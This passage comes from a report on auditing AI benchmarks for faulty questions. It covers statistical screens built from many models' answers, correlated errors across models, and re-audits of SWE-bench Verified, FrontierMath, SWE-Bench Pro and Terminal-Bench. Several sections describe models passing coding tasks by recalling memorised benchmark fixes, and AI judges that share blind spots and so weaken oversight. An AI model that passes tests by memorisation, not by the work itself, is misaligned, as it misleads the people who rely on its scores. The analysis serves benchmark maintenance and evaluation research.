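These rates do not estimate how many questions are faulty. A test at the 5% level can flag up to about 5% of sound questions, so the figures for MATH, a set of competition problems, may be little more than noise. On GSM8K, the rate depends heavily on which six models are included. A reversal can also occur because a smaller model has learned a fact that a larger one has not, which is plausible for PopQA and TriviaQA, both collections of short factual questions. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that specialised models can cause such reversals. They present one confirmed problem from each benchmark,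 including duplicate options, wrong reference answers and a fault in their own processing of MATH. They do not report what share of flags reviewers confirmed, so BSDProbe has no figure comparable to the 84% reported by Truong and colleagues.

Asking a question 20 times shows whether a model consistently gives the same wrong answer or varies between several, which a single right-or-wrong entry does not record. The order test does not use this information. If all six models fail a question on every attempt, their success rates never fall, so D is zero and the question passes the test.

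The share of GPQA questions flagged as suspect depends heavily on how a suspect question is defined. Hu and colleagues' BSDProbe, which looks for a significant drop in success anywhere along a series of six models, flags about half of the benchmark. Land and Bikel tested whether success falls as ability rises across 114 models as a whole, and their method flagged 4% of GPQA's Diamond subset. Small models often guess on questions this hard, so local drops are common. A maintainer with limited expert time would do better to start with the 4% flagged by Land and Bikel's method.

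## Experiments on which models an audit needs

The choice of models can determine which questions an audit flags. Hu and colleagues tested this on their own group of six models. They kept the weakest and the strongest and tried all 14 ways of dropping one, two or three of the other four. Dropping models could move a question on or off the review list. Anyone planning a re-audit therefore has to decide how many models to include and which ones, and revisit that decision whenever companies release new models.

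### Shrinking the pool on GSM8K

A benchmark often has answers from fewer than 100 language models, many of which share training data and design, whereas a large school exam may have tens of thousands of pupils from many backgrounds. Truong and colleagues worried that using such a small and uniform group could leave faulty questions undetected, so they measured precision at 50 on GSM8K with smaller pools of models, chosen in four ways.

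| What they varied | How they chose the models | What else changed with it |
|---|---|---|
| Number of models | Added models in random order, with ten different orders | Number of developers represented |
| Number of organisations | Drew 1 to 18 organisations at random and took all their models, ten times | Number of models |
| Model size | Took all open models up to a size limit | Number of models, and probably their strength |
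| Release date | Took all models released up to a cutoff date | Number of models, and probably their strength |

Precision rose in all four experiments. Truong and colleagues recommend using 60 to 80 models from at least ten organisations, including large models.

The experiments provide stronger evidence for using many models than for using diverse or recent ones. A later release cutoff adds newer models, but it also increases the number of models, which alone could explain the improvement. Changing the size limit or the number of organisations also changes the number of models. Separating these effects would require an experiment that keeps the number of models fixed and varies only their age or origin.

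Results also varied less between random draws as the pool grew, partly because larger draws overlap more. There were only 90 models to draw from, so any two draws of 80 share at least 70 models, and all draws of 90 are identical. The smaller spread is therefore weak evidence of how much the results would vary with a different set of 90.

Basic statistics give some independent support for the figure of 60 to 80 models. If the models are independent, the standard error of a correlation near zero is roughly one divided by the square root of the number of models. That is 0.22 for 20 models, 0.13 for 60 and 0.10 for 100, so going from 20 to 60 models reduces the error much more than going from 60 to 100. There is no sharp threshold, though. In their expert review, Truong and colleagues used fewer models than they recommend for two of the nine benchmarks, with 41 for AIR-Bench and 40 for ThaiExam.

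All four experiments used GSM8K, which strong models have nearly mastered. On a harder benchmark, many of the same 90 models would be guessing, and the number of models needed could be quite different.

### Twelve models against the answer key

In December 2026, Liang Yue and Eric Vance of the University of Colorado Boulder published a test with a much smaller pool and a much simpler rule. According to EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026), they gave 5,406 MMLU questions to twelve models, four each from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. They picked out the questions on which all twelve models agreed on an answer that differed from the one in the key.

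There were 69 such questions. Yue and Vance could settle 63, and the key was wrong on all of them. The models' shared answer was right on 61. Of the remaining two, one had no fully correct option, and on the other the experts chose an option that neither the key nor the models had given. One question with a wrong key asks what happens to US net exports and GDP when somebody imports a Chinese-made entertainment system. The keyed answer was that both fall, but the purchase adds to consumption exactly what it subtracts from net exports, so GDP stays the same, as all twelve models answered.

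Even if all six unsettled keys turn out to be right, 91% of the flags were correct, so an expert reviewing the list would waste little time. But the list missed many errors that an earlier manual check had found. *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024) re-annotated 5,700 questions from all 57 subjects, a set known as MMLU-Redux, and estimated that 6.49% of MMLU questions contain an error. The errors range from copying mistakes, such as an answer recorded as C when the source gave B, to questions with missing context. MMLU-Redux had corrected 85 of the keys in Yue and Vance's comparison. The twelve models unanimously disagreed with only 34 of those original keys, so the list missed the other 51.

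The human reviewers also missed many wrong keys. They had caught 34 of the 63 that the models found, or 54%. If they caught the same share of all wrong keys, their 85 corrections imply a total of nearly 160, or about 2.9% of the 5,406 questions. Ecologists estimate animal populations the same way, by marking the animals in a first catch and counting how many of them turn up in a second. The two searches together have found 114 wrong keys, so more than 40 would remain. The real number is probably higher, because people and models both notice glaring errors more easily, so the two searches overlap more than they would by chance.

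The low yield is partly due to the unanimity rule, since a single model giving a different answer keeps a question off the list. Suppose that each model gives the true answer to 93% of the wrongly keyed questions, independently of the others. All twelve models would then agree on the true answer to about 42% of these questions, close to the 40% found in Yue and Vance's audit. With 24 such models, the figure would fall to about 18%. Adding models under this rule shortens the list and makes a larger share of its entries real errors, but it also leaves out more of the wrongly keyed questions.

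The 94 medical questions from Nananukul and Kejriwal were selected with a looser rule, which required all twelve models to miss the key but only eight to agree on another answer. Claude Opus 5.5 judged each key without seeing the models' answers, and a second reviewer, told to defend the published key, re-examined every key that Claude rejected. Both rejected the key or the question on 59 of the 94 (63%). On 45 of those 59, the second reviewer's own answer matched the models'. The 63% rate is well below the 91% for MMLU, but the looser rule may not explain the whole gap, because the two studies also differ in subject matter and in who judged the keys.

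The same audit included 60 questions that all twelve models had answered correctly, and the second review upheld no flags on them. It also covered the 445 questions on which the four leading models disagreed with each other. Reviewers upheld 60 flags on these, of which four were for wrong keys, two for outdated keys, and the rest for ambiguous wording or a second option that was just as defensible. When strong models disagree on a faulty question, the fault thus seems to lie mostly in how the question is posed, while wrong keys seem more common where the models agree on an answer other than the key. Maintainers would need to check both groups of questions to find both kinds of fault.

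### Images that every classifier gets wrong

Nobody has a full list of MMLU's wrong answer keys, so researchers can only estimate the share that any method misses. ImageNet, a collection of photographs that each carry one of 1,000 class labels, allows a more direct count because people have relabelled all 50,000 validation images twice. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, used these new labels to study failure screens, which are rules for building a harder benchmark by keeping only the images that certain models get wrong. The designers hope to collect difficult images, but a model's correct answer also counts as wrong when the label is wrong.

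Guo ran 103 public image classifiers on the validation set. He checked the original labels against ReImageNet, the more thorough of the two relabellings, in which annotators drew a box around every noticeable object, and found that 11.1% were wrong. All 66 conventionally trained classifiers in his main analysis failed on the same 1,892 images. Excluding a few images that the annotators were unsure about, 61% of these had a wrong label. The other relabelling gives higher error rates, 15.7% overall and 69% among the images that all 66 classifiers failed on.

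A short formula links these figures:

θ = πc / f

Here π is the share of wrong labels in the whole set, c is the share of wrongly labelled images that survive the screen, f is the share of all images that survive, and θ is the share of survivors with a wrong label. Out of N images, πN have wrong labels and cπN of those survive, while fN images survive in total, so θ = cπ/f. A screen therefore concentrates wrong labels whenever c is larger than f, that is, when wrongly labelled images survive more often than images in general.

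Solving for c shows how many of the wrong labels each screen would have found as an audit.

| Screen | Images left (f) | Wrong labels among them (θ) | Wrong labels found (c) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 11.1% | 100% |
| One classifier, a ResNet-50, fails | about 25% | 28% | about 63% |
| All 66 classifiers fail | 3.8% | 61% | about 21% |

With one classifier, a reviewer would check about 12,500 images and find nearly two thirds of the wrong labels. With 66 classifiers, the reviewer would check fewer than 2,000 images and find about a fifth of the wrong labels. The same trade-off underlies Yue and Vance's results, but here it is measured on a set where the total number of wrong labels is known.

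A further 26% of the surviving images have a correct label but show several labelled objects, so a classifier may have named one of the others. Only 11% are what a benchmark designer wants, which is a correctly labelled picture of a single object that none of the 66 classifiers recognised. Guo also tried a rule that doesn't require unanimity, ranking the images by the classifiers' average confidence in the given label. When this rule was used to select the same number of images, 58% had a wrong label, and 77% were images that the unanimity rule had also selected. The two rules therefore give similar results when they select this many images, but a ranking lets a reviewer continue down the list to check more.

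### Where Guo's curve fails

Guo also tried to predict θ from the number of images left. Across 462 screens, the share of wrong labels rose by a factor of about 1.4 each time the number of images left halved. The factor was 1.34 when he tightened the screen by adding classifiers and 1.49 when he gave one classifier more randomly cropped views of each image. He fitted a curve to the 66 classifiers and tested it on two other families, 22 image–text models and 14 models with very large training sets, using the same photographs. The curve predicted their results to within 2.4 percentage points on average.

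The curve did much worse in three other cases. ImageNet-A, a well-known set of hard images, was built with a screen that limited the classifier to 200 classes. When Guo applied that rule to the validation images, the curve predicted that 60.4% of the labels would be wrong, but only 24.1% were. With fewer options, the classifier gets more images right, so fewer images survive the screen, but the share of wrong labels among them doesn't rise. When he allowed all 1,000 classes, the prediction was off by 4 percentage points.

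The curve underestimated the share of wrong labels on ImageNet-V2, a later set of 10,000 images collected by the same procedure. It predicted 46% wrong labels among the images that all 66 classifiers missed, but the true figure was 67%. On CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, it was too low by 10 percentage points on average. No such curve can hold for very strict screens. This one starts at 11.1% and grows by a factor of 1.4 with each halving of the images, so it passes 100% when about 1% of them are left.

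The CIFAR-10 result is the most useful for choosing models. Only 0.8% of the dataset's labels are wrong, but about half of the few images left after the more accurate classifiers' strictest screens were mislabelled. Guo suggests that these classifiers hardly ever fail on a correctly labelled image. A classifier that makes fewer genuine mistakes lowers f and leaves c about the same, so θ rises. More accurate models therefore produce shorter lists with a larger share of real faults, and if Guo is right, they don't miss more faults.

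### Similar models are not independent witnesses

When twelve models agree on an answer that contradicts the answer key, how much their agreement counts depends on how often they make the same mistake. The clearest example of agreement that adds no evidence is a single model repeating itself. *Unanimously Wrong* (Wang, Wang and Yang, 2026) studied a medical question-answering system that takes eight votes from one small model, Qwen3-8B, before it answers. On MedQA, which uses medical board exam questions, the eight votes agreed at once on 746 questions, or 59% of those tested. The shared answer was wrong on 100 of these (13.4%). On MedXpertQA, which has much harder questions, 79% of the unanimous votes were wrong.

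Wang and colleagues count a vote as wrong if it differs from the published key, so a unanimous vote for the true answer to a wrongly keyed question counts as a shared mistake. Some of the 100 shared mistakes are probably of this kind, since medical reviewers working with Truong and colleagues found MedQA questions with missing figures, too little clinical detail or options too similar to separate. If 2.9% of MedQA's keys were wrong, as estimated for MMLU, they would account for about 20 of the 100. Most of the rest would be real errors, so agreement between these votes would be a poor reason to doubt a key.

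Wang and colleagues also tested whether the model would abandon a unanimous answer after searching for evidence against it. The model voted again eight times after the search. On MedQA, the new majority abandoned 14.0% of the answers that differed from the key and 4.2% of those that matched it. When given the same instruction to reconsider but no documents, the model never changed its majority answer, so the evidence caused the changes. Auditors could use this test to sort suspect questions. The 86 or so answers that contradict the key and didn't change would be a good place to look for wrong keys, although many of them are presumably the model's mistakes.

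Different models also share mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compares the answers of 71 models to 14,042 MMLU questions from the HELM leaderboard. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average. If they had guessed at random among the three wrong options, they would have matched a third of the time. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, two models that were both wrong matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random guessing.

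Pairs of models from the same company agreed on more of their errors, but on HELM accuracy mattered more. In a regression, having the same developer added 2 percentage points to the predicted agreement, while both models being one standard deviation more accurate than average raised it from about 60% to 74%. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found the same tendency with a different measure of similarity. An auditor who chooses only the best models therefore gets those whose answers are most alike.

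Wrong keys may explain part of this pattern, because Kim and colleagues also treat the published key as correct. If 3% of the keys are wrong, a model that scores 75% misses 25 questions in every hundred, and up to three of those misses are correct answers marked wrong. For a model that scores 90%, up to three of its ten misses are. When two strong models both give the correct answer to such a question, the analysis counts it as a shared error. Strong models' real mistakes could therefore overlap less than these figures suggest, and repeating the analysis with corrected keys would show how much less.

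The number of organisations is only a rough guide to how many different models a pool contains. Kim and colleagues found that Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 chose the same wrong option on 99.87% of the questions that both missed, although neither company has described a connection between them. An auditor would count these as two models from two organisations, but they provide only as much information as one. Land and Bikel avoided such duplicates by choosing 114 models whose patterns of right and wrong answers all had pairwise correlations below 0.8. Any auditor who already has the response matrix can apply the same filter without running the models again.

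Unrelated models can still fail together if they run in the same set-up. *When Multi-LLM Agreement Misses Shared Errors* (2026) describes four AI systems that searched company filings for limits in loan agreements. In a sample of 220 filings where all four found nothing, other models that read the full documents found a limit in 16. The four systems missed these limits because of rules they had all inherited, such as which passages to select and how to read numbers, and not because they overlooked a clause they had seen. Similarly, the models in a response matrix usually share a prompt and a grader. If all of them fail a question, an auditor should first check whether the question reached them intact, because the fault may be in the audit itself.

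The models that review the flagged items can also miss the same errors. Guo used two strong models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, as judges and counted a label as wrong only if both rejected it. On validation images chosen by failure screens, 86% of the labels that both judges rejected were wrong, and the pair caught 68% of the wrong labels. On a sample from ImageNet-A, a human annotator found wrong labels on 14 of 140 images, and the pair caught one of them. It is therefore worth having a person also read a sample of the items that model judges have passed.

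### Strong models, unrelated models and recent models

If an auditor can add only one model, should it be a stronger one or one less like the rest? Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula that helps. They had pairs of models judge statements as true or false, and counted how often both accepted the same false statement. If the two models accept false statements at rates p₁ and p₂, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, that happens at the rate

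p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂))

The first term is the overlap that chance alone would produce, and the second is the extra overlap from similarity. Two models that each err 25% of the time, with a correlation of 0.36 between their errors, share an error on 13.0% of the false statements. Replacing one with a less similar model, so that the correlation is 0.26, lowers this to 11.1%. Keeping the correlation at 0.36 but using two models that each err only 10% of the time lowers it to 4.2%.

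The measurements are consistent with this arithmetic. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open models on five datasets, using a simple classifier to read each model's judgement from its internal activity. The average error correlation was 0.26 for pairs from different model families and 0.36 for pairs from the same family. But both models in a pair accepted the same false statement almost as often, 8.9% of the time for different families and 9.8% for the same family. With a second type of classifier, pairs from different families did slightly worse than pairs from the same family. An unrelated model therefore helps little if it is also less accurate.

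Land and Bikel's results support the same conclusion for audits of answer keys. Counting how many of the ten strongest models missed a question reached 91.5% precision, while counting misses across all 114 models reached 73.5%. The pool was the same in both cases, so the gain came from counting only the stronger models. The judge relied on strong models' arguments, which somewhat favours the ten-model rule, but that alone is unlikely to explain the 18-point gap.

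Weak models are still useful for some methods. The correlation statistics that Truong and colleagues use require models with a wide range of ability, because a question that every model in the pool fails drops out of the analysis. Counting how many strong models disagree with the answer key requires only strong models, so it costs much less when a maintainer has to run the models afresh. A reasonable plan is to use a leaderboard's stored answers for the broad pool and pay to run only the newest and strongest models.

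Beyond a handful of strong models, adding more from the same few companies mostly repeats what the others have shown. If n votes all have the same correlation r with each other, they carry as much information as n / (1 + (n − 1)r) independent votes. Gorbett and colleagues cite a finding that a panel of nine leading models, acting as judges, carried only about as much information as two independent votes. That implies a correlation of about 0.44, at which even an unlimited number of such judges would be equivalent to fewer than 2.3 independent votes.

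There is least evidence on whether an audit needs recent models. Newer models are usually stronger, and strength clearly helps, but none of these experiments separates the effect of a model's age from that of its ability or the size of the pool. Age itself could help or hurt. A recent model's training data includes facts that have changed since the benchmark came out, which would help it expose outdated answer keys. But that data is also more likely to include the benchmark itself, so the model may have memorised wrong keys and be less likely to expose them.

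Stanford researchers have published answers from 180 models, which would allow a direct test without running any models. A researcher could draw pools of 40 models from successive release periods, with the same mix of developers in each, and compare how many known faults appear among the first 50 questions flagged using each pool. Also matching the pools for average score would show whether the models' age matters apart from their ability. Agent benchmarks would need a separate study, because all the experiments described here used images, true-or-false statements or questions with a fixed answer. A single agent task can take hours to run, and Buchanan and colleagues had only 19 agents for Terminal-Bench, far fewer than the recommended 60 to 80. No experiment has yet measured how many faults a pool of that size would miss.

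## Case histories of benchmarks audited again after release

No controlled experiment covers agent tasks, so the best evidence on them comes from audits of published benchmarks. SWE-bench Verified, FrontierMath and Terminal-Bench 2.0 all had careful expert review before release, but later audits found faults in 16%, 42% and 31% of their items, respectively. A fourth benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, had a similar share of faulty items. After its audits, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and withdrew its recommendation of SWE-Bench Pro. The maintainers of FrontierMath and Terminal-Bench corrected their benchmarks, so only those two show how corrections changed scores and rankings.

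### SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench, released in 2023, tests whether a model can repair real software. Each task is a problem that a user reported in one of 12 open-source Python projects and that a developer later fixed. The model gets the report and the code from before the fix, and must write its own fix. That fix has to pass every one of a set of tests that the model cannot see. Some of these tests fail on the old code and should pass once the problem is fixed, and the others check that nothing else has broken.

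Developers wrote most of the tests in SWE-bench to check one particular fix, so a different but equally good fix can fail them. In 2024 OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of the tasks, with three engineers judging each task independently. They looked for tests that were too specific, descriptions that were too vague and set-ups that made tests fail for no good reason. The review produced SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks, and companies soon reported scores on it whenever they released a leading model.

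By early 2026 progress had slowed, with the top score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), published in February, describes an audit to determine whether the remaining failures were due to the models or the benchmark. The auditors selected the 138 tasks that o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked every fault they reported. The reviewers found serious faults in 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%). In 49 of these, the tests accepted only one particular implementation. In 26, they checked for behaviour that the task description didn't mention, and the remaining seven had other faults.

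One faulty task comes from pylint, a program that checks Python code. A user had complained that its diagram tool ignored type hints, the notes programmers write to show what kind of value a variable holds. The developer who fixed this wrote a new function called `get_annotation`, which the tests import by name but the task description doesn't mention. A model can produce exactly the diagrams the user wanted and still fail, because the test file stops with an error if the function is missing.

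The 59.4% figure covers only tasks that o3 did not solve consistently, and unfair tests are one reason a model fails. The 82 flawed tasks make up 16% of the whole benchmark, still well above an earlier estimate of 5 to 10% by the research group Epoch AI, which the blog post *State of Benchmarks* cites. The 16% is a minimum because the audit left out the 362 tasks that o3 solved consistently. Those are unlikely to have tests that reject correct work, but some may have tests that accept incomplete work.

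Models passed many of the 82 faulty tasks. If they had failed all of them, the highest possible score would be 83.6%, and a model at 80.9% would have almost nothing left to gain. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the auditors had judged almost impossible. Those tasks are worth 6.2 percentage points, slightly more than the six months of progress that prompted the audit. If all 31 are among the 82, GPT-5.2 failed at most 51 faulty tasks. A model with the top score fails about 95 tasks in total, so that many faulty tasks would explain roughly half of its failures.

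At least some of these unlikely passes came from memory. In one task from the web framework Django, the tests require a new option named `edit_only`, which the description does not explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2 mentioned the option in its written reasoning, along with roughly which Django release had added it. OpenAI then checked one model each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. For certain tasks, all three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the task description, which is strong evidence that they had seen those tasks in training.

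Contamination and unfair tests make each other worse, because a model that remembers the original fix passes a test requiring an unstated function name, while a model that reasons from the description fails. OpenAI concludes that gains on SWE-bench Verified increasingly reflect exposure to the benchmark during training. The examples show such exposure for individual tasks, but they don't show how much of the benchmark any model had memorised, or that newer models had memorised more of it than older ones. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and asked other developers to do the same. It published no corrected scores, so nobody knows whether the rankings would have changed.

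### SWE-Bench Pro

OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead, a benchmark of longer tasks drawn from both public and private code. OpenAI had found fewer and milder cases of contamination there, but had not yet audited the tests. A post on the forum LessWrong the next day, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, agreed that many tasks in SWE-bench Verified were broken but objected to the replacement.

Scores on the 731 public tasks of SWE-Bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited the benchmark, and in July 2026 it stopped recommending it. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken.

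The audit began with an automatic filter that checked the instructions, the tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks. AI agents then investigated each flagged task in a working copy of its code, where they could run the tests and see how neighbouring code handled similar cases, since the surrounding code may make obvious a requirement that the description omits. After several investigations of each task, a researcher read the summaries and made the final decision. The audit classified 200 tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark, as broken.

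Five engineers also reviewed each of the 286 tasks, judging it from the description, the tests and the original fix before they looked at the AI analysis. They counted 249 faulty tasks, or 34.1% of the benchmark. They disagreed with the agents most about tests that check too little and let incomplete work pass. The engineers chose this as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark, compared with 4.1% for the agents. Agents may find lenient tests harder to notice because there is no failed attempt to investigate.

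Both reviews covered only flagged tasks, so neither count measures the fault rate of the whole benchmark. Any faults the filter missed among the other 445 tasks would add to either count. The reviewers might also have called some sound tasks broken, and with no unflagged tasks mixed in, there is no way to tell how often.

Models can also pass broken tasks. A model that scores 80.3% fails 144 of the 731 tasks, so it must pass at least 56 of the 200 that the agents judged broken, or 105 of the engineers' 249. Lenient tests explain only some of these passes. Excluding tasks with lenient tests, the agents still found about 170 broken tasks and the engineers about 180, both more than the model fails. It must therefore have passed at least 26 tasks by the agents' count, or 36 by the engineers', whose tests were too strict or whose descriptions were incomplete or misleading. It may have guessed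 the missing requirements from the surrounding code, or remembered them. Broken tasks thus both raised and lowered scores on SWE-Bench Pro, and subtracting them from the maximum would not give a reliable ceiling.

### FrontierMath

FrontierMath is a set of original mathematics problems that take a specialist hours or days to solve. Epoch AI built it with funding from OpenAI, and expert mathematicians wrote and vetted the problems. Tiers 1–3 range from undergraduate to advanced graduate level, and Tier 4 is research-level. A model submits a short program that returns its answer, often a single number, and the grader compares the answer with the key. All but twelve of the problems are private, so outsiders cannot look for errors as they can in GSM8K.

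When FrontierMath was released, Epoch AI estimated that 7% of its problems were faulty. In October 2025 it knew of uncorrected errors in only 2%, but *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025) cautiously assumed 10%. The article pooled 127 runs by various models on Tiers 1–3. The best single run solved 29% of the problems, and 57% were solved in at least one run. Epoch AI guessed that more runs would never raise the pooled figure above 70%. With 10% assumed faulty, about 20% of the problems seemed out of reach for the models of the time.

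Errors then came to light a few at a time. The change log in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records two corrections to Tier 4 problems in January 2026. One fault was in the grader, so Epoch AI regraded the stored answers, and five entries gained a point, all of them versions of GPT-5 or GPT-5.2. The other was in the problem statement, so Epoch AI ran the corrected problem on every model that had scored above 10% on Tier 4, and only two versions of GPT-5.2 solved it. With 48 problems in the scored set, each correction could change a model's score by about two percentage points. Epoch AI also found a mistake in the wording of one public problem, which several models had been answering correctly as worded.

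On 11 May 2026, Epoch AI posted a notice in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch AI expected most of the flags to be correct, but waited for a full human review before changing any scores. A month later it released version 2 and listed the changes in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*.

| | Tiers 1–3 | Tier 4 | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
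| Problems in version 1 | 300 | 50 | 350 |
| Corrected | 123 | 12 | 135 |
| Removed | 5 | 7 | 12 |
| Share corrected or removed | 43% | 38% | 42% |
| Problems in version 2 | 295 | 43 | 338 |

The final share was six times the estimate made at release, and higher than the AI-assisted review had suggested. If models had failed every problem in Tiers 1–3 that Epoch AI later corrected or removed, the highest possible score would have been about 57%, which matches the pooled runs' result from October 2025. Many of the problems that had seemed too hard for any model were therefore probably faulty, although the unsolved problems and the faulty ones need not be the same, since a model can sometimes match the answer key despite an error.

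Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes the errors as "small but critical" and reports that scores rose for all models while the rankings stayed similar. Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's newest model at the time, took first place with 87% on Tiers 1–3 and 88% on Tier 4. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* had reported version 1 scores for GPT-5.4 Pro of 50% on Tiers 1–3 and 38% on Tier 4. The increase between these records reflects both a newer model and a corrected benchmark.

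If GPT-5.4 Pro failed every faulty problem, its 50% on Tiers 1–3 would mean that it solved about 87% of the sound ones, the same share that Fable 5 reached on version 2. Its 38% on Tier 4 would mean that it solved about 61% of the sound problems, far below Fable 5's 88%. The corrections could therefore explain the whole jump on Tiers 1–3, but on Tier 4 the newer model was probably better as well. The 87% and 61% are upper limits, because they would be lower if GPT-5.4 Pro got any faulty problems right.

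GPT-5.2 allows a more direct comparison because it has Tier 4 scores on both versions. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro solves math problems that stumped every AI model* reports that GPT-5.2 scored 17% on version 1 at its highest reasoning setting. The January correction raises that to about 19%. Epoch AI's results page, *GPT-5.2*, lists 32% on version 2. If the settings match, the model went from solving 9 of 48 problems to 13 of 41. Removing seven problems it had failed would alone have raised its score to 22%, and the other ten points come from four more correct answers. With a difference of only four problems, some of the gain may be luck.

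OpenAI has access to all 290 scored problems in Tiers 1–3 of version 1 and to the solutions of 237. In Tier 4, it has 28 of the 48 problems, with their solutions. This access raises a concern about contamination, but Epoch AI withholds the remaining solutions and problems, so scores on the two groups can be compared. In Tiers 1–3, GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52% of the problems whose solutions OpenAI has and 42% of the others. In Tier 4, it solved 25% of the problems OpenAI has and 55% of those withheld. Neither difference is statistically significant, and they point in opposite directions, so there is no evidence here that access helped. But with only 20 problems withheld in Tier 4, this comparison could miss a small effect.

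### Terminal-Bench 2.0 to 2.1

Each task in Terminal-Bench 2.0 received hours of human review before release, but within months more than 50 reports of faulty tasks were open. Z.ai, the Chinese company behind the GLM models, published its own audit in 2026. It changed the software environment of every task so that the tasks would run properly under Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. A missing utility, for example, had been crashing the agent. Z.ai reported that these changes alone raised Claude Opus 4.5's score from 52.4% to 57.9%. It also rewrote the instructions for 11 tasks where they conflicted with the tests.

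Buchanan and colleagues combined these earlier findings with their own. Of the 28 tasks repaired in version 2.1, 11 came from Z.ai's list, five from other public reports, and 14 from the new audit (two tasks appear in more than one of these groups). The researchers had first studied 15 tasks and about 1,500 attempts at them to decide what kinds of fault to look for. They then gave the AI auditors a short list of fault types, each tied to a likely repair, because open-ended criticism was hard to compare and act on. Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, working from the same list, agreed closely across all 89 tasks, with a kappa of 0.80 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

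Where a task's instructions conflicted with its test, Z.ai edited the instructions to state what the test required, while Buchanan and colleagues more often edited the test to accept any correct solution. They kept Z.ai's repair on only four of the 11 tasks. They argue that stating the test's requirements gives away part of the solution, while a fairer test leaves the task as hard as its writer intended. Z.ai had also told agents on five tasks not to open images or PDF files directly, because its set-up could not handle them. Version 2.1 leaves out that instruction because it would handicap an agent that can read images.

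Some tasks had allowed too little memory or time even for the known-correct solution. The repaired version gives each of these tasks at least 1.5 times what that solution and its tests need. The researchers chose a fixed rule because tuning the limits for each task would have required many more runs and left more room for personal judgement.

They then ran 19 agents, each a model plus the program that gives it tools, on both versions. The order of the agents changed little. The rank correlation was 0.958 (1 would mean no change), with a 95% confidence interval from 0.881 to 0.979. Individual scores moved by up to 12 percentage points and positions by up to three places. Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code climbed three places and ended more than seven points above the trend for the other agents, while GPT-5.4 in Codex gained less than the trend. The broad order is therefore similar on both versions,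 but a claim that one agent beats another by a few points may hold on only one.

The pass rates for individual tasks show where the change came from.

| Task | What was wrong | Pass rate in 2.0 | Pass rate in 2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| polyglot-c-py | Tests and instructions conflicted | 5.0% | 80.0% |
| caffe-cifar-10 | Conflict, and too few resources | 5.0% | 69.2% |
| mteb-retrieve | Conflict, and drift | 15.0% | 41.7% |
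| query-optimize | Conflict, and too few resources | 50.0% | 43.3% |
| build-pov-ray | Drift | 75.0% | 68.3% |
| overfull-hbox | Drift | 53.3% | 36.7% |

Pass rates rose on 17 of the 28 repaired tasks, fell on ten and stayed the same on one. Together the changes add about 4.2 points to the average score on the full benchmark, and 3.4 of that comes from the five tasks whose old tests had mostly been rejecting valid work. The largest fall was on overfull-hbox, where a broken set-up had left the old tests with no correct file to compare against, so they accepted answers that the repaired tests reject.

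Drift caused 12 of the 28 defects but had surprisingly little effect on scores. This is partly because it broke the benchmark's own stored solution without stopping the agents, which can try another software version when one fails. Drift was the only fault in eight tasks. After repair, the pass rate fell on six of these, rose on one and stayed the same on one, an average change of about −4.6 points. On build-pov-ray and three similar tasks, the maintainers repaired only the stored solution, which the agents never see. Pass rates on those four still moved by up to 6.7 points, so differences of that size between versions can be due to chance.

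Even on the repaired tasks, scores depend on the time limit. More than half of all failed attempts ended because time ran out, though the share ranged from 18% with Google's Gemini CLI to 68% with Claude Code. GPT-5.4 scored about 20 points higher in Codex than in Terminus-2, the benchmark's standard agent program, but most of that gap closed when both had up to 32 times as long. Much of the gap therefore came from differences in speed rather than skill. Buchanan and colleagues conclude that maintainers should re-examine time and memory limits along with the tasks.

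They call the backlog of unrepaired faults "benchmark maintenance debt" and argue that benchmarks should have regular releases, as software does. Each version would have a number, a public list of changes and a digest for every task. A digest is a short code computed from the task's files, and it changes if anyone alters them. When someone proposes an edit to a task, maintainers can have an AI auditor review the edit and have a program rebuild the task and run the known-correct solution. Terminal-Bench has since added the workflow to its regular task reviews.

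The main argument for repeating the audit is that drift will continue. But the pass rates suggest that drift alone had not yet distorted the scores much, so tests that reject good work are a more pressing reason. Rerunning the stored solutions doesn't reveal these faulty tests, because the solutions pass the tests that were written around them. Users' reports and records of failed attempts do reveal them, and a maintainer can collect both continuously without changing the benchmark each time.

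Buchanan and colleagues also tried their workflow on 34 tasks drawn at random from an early version of Harbor-Index, a collection built from 29 benchmarks. Harbor-Index's developers reviewed all 34 by hand. The workflow flagged 14 tasks, and the developers confirmed 12 of them. It missed faults that they found in tasks from three of the source benchmarks, including a wrong reference answer and a question with two plausible answers. This is a fairer test of the workflow than the comparison with Terminal-Bench's own repairs.

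### Why these cases do not give a general fault rate

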